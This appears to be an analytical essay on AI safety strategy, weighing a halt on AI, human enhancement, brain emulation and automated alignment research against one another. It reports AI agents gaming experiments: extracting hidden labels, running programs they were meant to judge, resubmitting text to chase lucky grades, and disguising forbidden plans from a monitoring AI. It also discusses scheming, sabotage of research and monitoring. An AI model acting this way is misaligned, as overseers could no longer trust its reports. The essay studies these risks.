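### The plan to halt AI and enhance people

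Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize biological enhancement more than emulation in their book's supplement. Its page *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* lists research on genetic selection and editing of embryos, gene editing in adult brains, and brain-computer interfaces. Yudkowsky and Soares add that smarter people could help even without solving alignment. These people could design better treaties, and they could speed up medical progress, which would weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI.

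Biological enhancement does not require scanning a brain and rebuilding it in software. But Carlsmith notes that enhanced people still depend on living brains, so they cannot be copied or sped up as emulations can.

Changes to embryos would take especially long to help with alignment. Suppose the methods take five years to develop, the children take 25 years to grow up and train, and they then need ten years to solve alignment. The halt would have to last 40 years. If it had a 50% chance of lasting through each decade, as the Plan A team estimates for its own deal, it would have about a 6% chance of lasting that long. Enhancing adults would save most of the 25 years, if anyone could do it. Emulation is currently no quicker, since even optimistic forecasts put the emulation of a human brain in the late 2040s.

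Yudkowsky and Soares therefore insist on stopping the AI race first. They think enhancement might make alignment solvable if many enhanced researchers had years or decades to work on it, but they do not expect those researchers to win a six-year race against the AI industry. They are unsure that enhancement would work and want governments to explore other options. They also argue that people who reject enhancement can still support the halt.

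The LessWrong memo is much more sceptical about emulation but also says that it depends on a halt. It says most of the value lies in a scenario where a worldwide moratorium lets the technology mature and emulations then greatly reduce the risk from AI, and that both conditions are unlikely.

AI might shorten the halt. The memo estimates that after AGI arrives, researchers would need 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons respond and change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a person. A much less durable agreement could cover the total of 7 to 20 months. But people would be relying on an AGI to help build the researchers meant to find out whether AGI was safe. A narrower AI that only traced neurons or ran laboratory equipment would be easier to trust, though it would save less time.

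MIRI's update describes another reason Soares gives for switching from AI to human enhancement. Regulators may find it hard to tell when AI is safe enough for development to resume. He thinks emulation and enhancement carry much lower risks and that success would be easier to recognise. The claim about recognising success is more convincing when testing intelligence than when testing motives. Switching also only postpones the regulators' decision, because the enhanced researchers would eventually have to persuade someone that their AI design was safe.

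### Brain-like AI on the way

Work on brain emulation could speed up the danger it is meant to prevent. Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* that this work may instead produce neuromorphic AI, which copies some of the brain's design but not closely enough to be an emulation. Such a system could have much of a brain's ability without a person's values.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this objection. An emulation needs scans, models of individual cells and an account of how the brain learns, and researchers will not complete all of these at once. AI developers could use the first successes long before anyone could emulate a person. The essay therefore argues that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm, although a finished emulation would probably be worth its risks. It also argues that a secret project probably could not prevent leaks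 until it finished.

Researchers might also use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain. The essay describes a hypothetical model that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually becomes alien as its artificial learning rules take effect. The wrong learning rules could change a person even if the wiring was perfect. The LessWrong memo compares the likely result to long-term drug use, which can leave someone recognisable but with a different personality and emotional control. Leaving learning out wouldn't solve this, since a researcher who can't form new memories can't carry out a long project.

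Some kinds of emulation research may be safer than others. The essay allows that wiring diagrams could be safer, because researchers can map a brain without working out how it learns. A commenter on the LessWrong copy is enthusiastic about certain mapping projects for AI safety. Eth likewise argues that emulation depends more on detailed measurements and brain-like AI more on general concepts. Eth would therefore favour tiny probes that record activity inside living brain cells, arguing that emulation probably cannot succeed without them.

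AI companies have made rapid progress since 2014 without copying the brain closely, so partial results from neuroscience may add less to the danger than Bostrom feared then. Those results could matter more during a halt, because a method that learned as much as a brain does from as little data might be exactly what a covert project with few chips needed. Inspectors enforcing the research ban in MIRI's draft treaty would have to decide which brain research to allow, and research on how brains learn, which emulation requires, would be among the hardest cases.

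### A second transition

Even with brain emulation, humanity would still have to deal with superintelligent AI. Salamon calls emulation "not a stable state", because emulated researchers could design AI faster than living ones. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that humanity would then face two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to ultimately more powerful AI.

Suppose that going straight to superintelligent AI carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, and that introducing emulations carries a 10% risk. Building emulations first is safer only if the emulations reduce the later risk from AI to below 33%. Now suppose the attempt to build emulations has a 50% chance of producing brain-like AI instead, which carries a 60% risk of catastrophe. The emulations would then have to reduce the later risk to below about 11% for the attempt to be worthwhile.

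Eth accepts that there would be two transitions but expects the first to be fairly mild, because billions of minds with human intelligence already exist and none has taken over the world. Emulations would also have trouble improving themselves quickly, because the brain's design is so messy. They could make the second transition safer by working faster and by giving AI much more feedback about human values. Eth argues that making AI more like a brain at first makes it more dangerous, because it becomes harder to align, but eventually makes it safer, once it is similar enough to share human values. Eth therefore supports only work that brings emulation closer without making brain-like AI more likely to come first.

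This defence is weaker if companies use emulations as ordinary workers. Eth describes a world from Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) in which emulations do nearly all jobs and employers copy the most profitable ones. Hanson expects these emulations to be more careful, patient and cooperative than most people today, which should help with safety. But the economy would be much more competitive, and a firm struggling to survive might skip precautions when building AI.

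Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, tentatively conclude that emulation is safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. This counts against waiting through a long halt while chips accumulate, since the first successful emulation might then have enough hardware to run thousands of copies at once. A cap on chip production would reduce the problem.

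Eckersley and Sandberg also find that the danger depends heavily on computer security. If owners can protect their processors, emulation is comparatively safe and researchers should share their methods openly. If computing power is easy to steal, emulation could upset the balance of power between countries, and openness may make matters worse. A thief who copied an emulated researcher would also have a skilled worker to exploit. Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards the more secure case, but the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are a reason to plan for the less secure one.

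### Human motives with unusual power

Carlsmith doubts that human motives are enough to make emulations safe. People usually live together peacefully, but he thinks this is largely because society can restrain any individual. History does not show that people routinely refuse to take power when they have a good chance of success. A thousand fast copies in charge of an AI laboratory might have such a chance. People also tend to resist attempts to switch them off or change their values, which AI developers may want a safe system to accept. Carlsmith adds that it could be easier to give an AI the right motives than to make an emulation that has them.

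Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that enhanced people might try to seize power. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and have them work in an institution with good incentives. They consider this much more manageable than controlling an AI with alien motives. That is reasonable for modest biological enhancement, where colleagues can still follow what a researcher is doing, but less reassuring for emulations that can do ten years' work between annual reviews.

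Copies of a trustworthy person might still develop different values. Shulman suggests testing a saved copy thoroughly, using it for a limited time, and then replacing it with another from the same saved state. This would prevent gradual changes in values and keep every worker at peak productivity, but each replacement would lack what the previous copy had learned. The laboratory could save a new version after each discovery, but that would also save any change in values since the last version.

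The same method would give a government as many identical, loyal soldiers and officials as its computers could run. Shulman notes that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent dictatorship. He also expects competition to favour groups of copies whose members willingly accept deletion, since employers could use them more efficiently. A country that forbade such deletion might fall behind one that allowed it. Over time, the most influential emulations could be those that were easiest to use, and their values might be far from those of the original volunteers.

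However, resetting copies could help enforce a slowdown. Shulman proposes that rival states send joint teams of emulated inspectors into each other's facilities, with each state supplying copies it trusts. The inspectors could send out only short, public messages about violations, and would return to an earlier saved state after the visit. They could examine an AI laboratory's secrets without remembering them afterward, which might solve one of the hardest problems in verifying an agreement.

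### Consent, copying and deletion

An emulation that thinks and feels as a person does would have a strong claim to be treated as one. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that ordinary methods of making AI safe could seriously wrong it. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company confines her, monitors her thoughts, tricks her into believing she has escaped, and erases her memory when she makes the wrong choice. It changes her values until she behaves as it wants, deleting many versions of her in the process.

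Bradley and Saad identify ten possible wrongs in this story, including suffering, exploitation and the denial of political rights. They reject the excuse that deleting Emma is self-defence, because most of the deleted versions pose no immediate threat and the company knowingly created any danger. Her eventual agreement does not justify her treatment either, since it results from deception and manipulation. They would delay such systems until developers can avoid these wrongs, but they do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

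If human motives are not enough to keep emulations safe, laboratories will want to confine, monitor and reset them. Those precautions are much harder to justify for a person than for a machine without interests. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the ethical problems with enhancement have to be weighed against the danger that superintelligence will kill everyone. An emergency might justify some restrictions, but not avoidable cruelty. Deceiving the emulated researchers would also give them a reason to turn against the laboratory.

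A laboratory could avoid some of the wrongs in Emma's story by copying one informed volunteer instead of assembling a new mind from many brains. The volunteer could agree in advance to the scan and the work, but each copy would live its own life and might change its mind, so a fair agreement would let every copy refuse tasks or stop. If a copy wanted to stop, the laboratory could, with the copy's agreement, store it instead of deleting it.

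Frequent resets are the hardest practice to defend. Shulman describes copies that do a short task at peak productivity and are then deleted. If a laboratory filled 1,000 posts with such copies and replaced each one hourly, it would delete nearly nine million a year. Some volunteers might sincerely accept this. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. But losing an hour of memories is different from moving to a new body, and a copy might feel differently about deletion when its own turn came.

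Ethical problems would arise before anyone emulated a person, because researchers would first have to test the technology on animals, and some early emulations might work badly and suffer. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with living animals. An experiment that would be cruel to a living mouse would then need a similar justification if done on an emulated mouse.

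Treating emulations decently would not eliminate the gain from copying them and running them faster. The 10,000 researcher-years in the earlier example already allow for sleep, weekends and holidays, because living researchers take them too. The main loss would be control over drift, since copies that kept their memories could change their values. Safety would then depend on limiting what any group of emulations could do. Emulations of different volunteers could check each other's work, and living people could control the hardware and decide whether to build any AI the emulations designed. Copies might accept close monitoring for a fixed period, as submarine crews do, if they could leave afterwards and the laboratory had set aside enough computing power for them to keep living.

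## Having AI do the alignment research

Even optimistic forecasts put human brain emulation about 20 years away, but AI already does some alignment research. Developers could hold AI at a level useful for this work but well short of superintelligence, then have it do most of the remaining research. Success would depend on whether people can tell good alignment research from bad.

### Able enough to help, too weak to take over

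Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops. Better AI can speed up both the work of making AI more capable and the work of making it safe. If only capability work speeds up, human safety researchers will be too few and too slow to keep pace. Carlsmith calls the effort to strengthen the safety loop "AI for AI safety", the title of another 2025 essay in his series. He wants developers to find a "sweet spot" in which AI does a lot of good safety work but can't cause a catastrophe, either because it lacks the ability or because they have contained it.

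The milestone he recommends is an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that an OpenAI team set itself nearly the same goal in 2023. The team later collapsed, but Jan Leike, who co-led it and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, still thinks reaching that goal is much easier than aligning AI smarter than people.

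Carlsmith argues that an AI that does alignment research is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could build the AI researcher first and finish sooner with its help. The AI researcher might also succeed where people alone would fail.

The sweet spot exists only if AI becomes good at alignment research before it can overpower people. Carlsmith expects any AI that could take control to be capable of top-level alignment research too, so the research ability should arrive no later than the ability to take control. If AI is improving quickly, the interval between the two might last only a few months, which is why Carlsmith still considers restraint extremely important. Plan A would lengthen the interval by halting development once AI is about as able as the most brilliant people.

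A commenter on *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* argues that there is no such interval, because an AI that is very good at steering the world towards a goal will kill everyone if the goal is wrong, and one that isn't will be no use for aligning something much smarter. This argument depends on research ability and power over the world being a single skill. AI's recent successes in mathematics suggest that an AI can have the first without the second, at least for research that needs little contact with the world.

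### Kinds of research and how to check them

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. The table uses his categories, except that it gives proofs their own row, while he groups them with ordinary science.

| Kind of work | Example in alignment | How people check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a score | Training a model to lie less often on a test | Repeat the test with new questions | The model learns the test and still lies elsewhere |
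| Experiment | Finding out what makes a model start to deceive | Repeat it and test what it predicts | The explanation fits weak models but not strong ones |
| Proof | Showing that a monitor catches every attack of a defined type | Check each step, by hand or with a program | Real attacks do not fit the definition |
| Conceptual argument | Deciding whether all the evidence shows that an AI is safe | Think about it and argue | Everyone makes the same mistake |

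Mathematical proofs are the clearest success so far. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* A computer program checked the proof, so mathematicians didn't have to trust the agents' motives or follow their reasoning. An AI that wanted to mislead people would gain little by submitting a false proof to such a program.

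But the program confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. For the Navier–Stokes problem, mathematicians had agreed years earlier on exactly what had to be proved. To prove that an AI is honest, someone would first have to define honesty mathematically and show that the definition fits a real neural network. The theorem behind Scientist AI has this difficulty because its guarantee depends on two numbers nobody can compute.

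Conceptual work is the hardest to check because people can't test the answers before they need them. Philosophers and political thinkers can disagree for generations, as Carlsmith notes, while experimental scientists usually settle their disputes. In alignment, the decisive test would be to give a powerful AI real opportunities to do harm, and a failure might be irreversible.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, adds that choosing what to measure is itself conceptual work, even though researchers usually do it as part of an experiment. So an AI that excels at raising scores still depends on someone's judgement that the scores are meaningful. Cotton-Barratt warns that training for the best available measure of alignment could give worse results than following researchers' best guess about how to train a model well.

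### What AI researchers have achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on a small version of a central problem, which is how people can supervise AI smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a weak language model label the training examples for a stronger one, which had to learn which of two chat replies people would prefer. They scored each training method by how much of the gap between the models it recovered:

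score = (strong model's accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Two of the researchers spent a week tuning methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels, those scores would mean accuracies of about 65% and 79%.

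The agents could submit answers as often as they liked, so they partly fitted their methods to the test. Their best method's results on other tasks are therefore more informative. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gives these as 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in computer code. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' leading methods on one of Anthropic's production models, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

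The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the coding task, the agents were supposed to train a model to judge programs, but they ran the programs to see which worked. After Wen and colleagues patched their system, the agents found new ways to cheat.

A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used stricter controls. It gave Claude agents ten known faults to reduce in small models, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. For each fault, five agents worked for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a training method, training the model for about half an hour and checking its scores on several tests. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method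 that closed 90% of the gap to perfection on two tests and none on a third would score zero.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favored the agents because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150.

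Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to the intended use, in which a weaker AI aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, against 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was aligning, scoring 156 against 158 on a capability index. The early version had also already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the score on the same audit.

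AI has been less successful at interpretability, the study of how models work inside. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests agents on a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, each of which should respond to a particular concept. The best agents scored 93 at finding features that respond to the right text, close to the experts' 99. They were much worse at showing what features cause. When they had to use features to change what the model wrote, they scored 31 and the experts scored 58.

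### What happens when the target is vague

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact that show how much the choice of target matters. In one, Claude agents had to write an essay arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and another AI graded it. The agents soon noticed that the grades varied at random. After about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed, because they kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a lucky grade. The researchers asked them to do proper research instead, but they kept chasing the score. One agent went back to collecting evidence when it restarted without its earlier conversation, but returned to chasing the score after losing first place.

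In another run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that later training would not remove. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they unexpectedly invented harder tests and solved the problem properly. A repeat of the run went much the same way. But as the work went on, the agents' descriptions of it became harder for people to understand.

Studies disagree about how much human guidance still helps. Chen and colleagues found that giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues had already chosen the tests, whereas the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* had to create new ones, which is conceptual work by Cotton-Barratt's definition.

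Companies report a similar division of labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company's systems could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

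### Subtly bad work

An AI that wanted power could sabotage the alignment research it was given by returning work with a flaw that reviewers would miss, or by holding back its best ideas. To rule this out, developers need an AI they can already trust, which is what the research is supposed to produce.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if no AI sabotages anything. Training rewards an AI for work that human reviewers approve, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes, and they can produce far more research than anyone has time to read.

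Papers that report their results accurately can also lead to a wrong conclusion when taken together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI is secretly working against its developers, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the AI is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same questionable assumption about how AI behaves, they may provide little more evidence than a single paper, which would leave the chance at about 33%. A developer who treated them as independent would then greatly underestimate the danger.

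Such errors may also accumulate. Bowkis and colleagues describe a chain in which each generation of AI helps assess the next. If each assessment had a 2% chance of approving a misaligned AI, a chain of ten would have an 18% chance of approving at least one, and that AI would then help assess its successors.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that human-level AI would not have to align a superintelligence straight away. Its first task might be to align a system slightly more capable than itself, much as people have to now. Taking smaller steps makes each alignment problem easier but requires more steps, so the plan works only if the risk at each step falls faster than the number of steps grows.

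Carlsmith replies that developers could begin without fully trustworthy AI. The first systems able to do alignment research might not be scheming (secretly working to gain power), especially if they resemble current models, which he thinks are probably not scheming. If the first systems were scheming, tests might detect it. If the tests missed it, developers could still use the AI for work they can check thoroughly, though he finds this frightening and would accept it only temporarily.

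Monitoring gives some evidence about cheating but little about scheming. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the figure is weak evidence about an AI that does try hard.

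### Ways to get judgement worth trusting

Carlsmith would automate experiments first, then use them to find out how to check the rest of the research. For example, researchers could take a recent physics result that an AI has never seen and ask non-specialists to reach it with the AI's help. They could test whether the non-specialists choose the right answer more often when two AIs argue for opposite answers. Automated researchers could run thousands of such trials. They could also plant errors in papers and measure which review methods find them.

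Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods, such as debate, are sufficient. These methods break a hard judgement into easier parts, but some of the parts still need judgement. Nobody has a good way to combine the answers when they depend on shared assumptions, as the ten papers do.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* (Clymer, 2025) suggests "training for truth-seeking", which means training AI to reason well rather than to reach conclusions that people already accept. Graders would score how an AI responds to evidence and whether it identifies the main uncertainties, using questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loans affect university enrolment. Developers would train several such AIs in slightly different ways and have them debate important decisions. To test the method, they could withhold everything written after 2020 and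 see whether the AIs predict later events and rediscover later findings.

Clymer concedes that this fails if the AI is after approval, because it would seem truthful only while that won approval. One critic in the comments worries that the AI's mistakes will be very hard to tell from good work. Another argues that an AI may recognise when it is working on a question that people don't know how to grade. Rediscovering old findings would be good evidence of an AI's ability, but much weaker evidence that it would be honest about questions nobody can answer yet, such as whether the next AI is safe.

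How much this matters depends partly on how much alignment research is conceptual. One commenter thinks AI with no interesting ideas of its own could still speed up safety work five to ten times by doing week-long technical tasks. A critic replies that this would require those tasks to be more than 90% of the work. The critic's arithmetic is broadly right, because the work left to people limits the speedup, just as waiting for experiments would limit emulations. If AI did 80% of the work instantly, the project would go at most five times faster.

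Automation may also help capability research more than alignment research. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that companies can judge capability by simple measures such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Chen and colleagues worry that some alignment failures appear only when an AI works for days, which makes each experiment slow. An AI that does both kinds of research could therefore widen the gap between them unless a slowdown limits capability research.

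### Researchers without goals

Non-agentic AI could do some of this research with less risk of sabotage. It would propose hypotheses, predict results and look for flaws in arguments, while people ran the experiments. Carlsmith notes that a research field can have a long-term aim even if some of the systems contributing to it do not, and that an AI studying how models work may not need to know much about its own situation.

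How much human involvement slows the research depends on how long the experiments run. The agents in the August study tried about 150 methods for each fault in two days. If a person had spent half an hour setting up and reading each one, that alone would have taken 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks. For experiments that run for a week, half an hour of human time adds little delay. Chen and colleagues also recommend building a predictor to identify experiments that are not worth running, which could save time if the predictor is good.

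Non-agentic AI's advantage in trust is clearest for experiments. A system that can't submit answers or run code can't extract the labels from a scoring server, as the agents did in April. It could still suggest a method with a hidden shortcut, and a person might run it without noticing the shortcut. The advantage is smaller for conceptual work. A predictor with no goals has no motive to deceive, but its estimate that a new AI is safe could still be wrong, and people would have no better way to check it.

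### AI or emulation

| | AI researchers | Emulated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Already in use for well-defined tasks, and OpenAI aims for an automated researcher by March 2028 | Late 2040s on optimistic forecasts, or sooner with help from AGI |
| Cost of running one for an hour | $4–22 in Anthropic's two studies | $20,000–80,000, at perhaps five times human speed |
| Mistakes | May be unlike any a person would make | Probably those of the person copied |
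| Motives | Depend on training, and are hard to verify | Human, if the copy is faithful |

AI researchers would be available far sooner than brain emulations and cost far less, but a faithful emulation would have more trustworthy motives. Others would need to check the conceptual work of both, but human reviewers have long experience with human errors and almost none with AI errors.

Whether to rely on AI or brain emulation for alignment research depends largely on how long the slowdown lasts. A three-to-five-year agreement would give AIs time to do a great deal of this research, but emulation would not arrive in that time unless AI built it. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to count on either emulation or a long pause, and would put great effort into automating alignment research even though it could fail in many ways.

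If AI turns out to be reliable only at work people can check, developers could use it to speed up brain emulation rather than to do conceptual alignment research. People can compare an AI's tracing of a neuron with the original images, and its model of a mouse brain with recordings from the mouse. Emulated people could then do the conceptual research, provided the slowdown lasted long enough to scan a person's brain.
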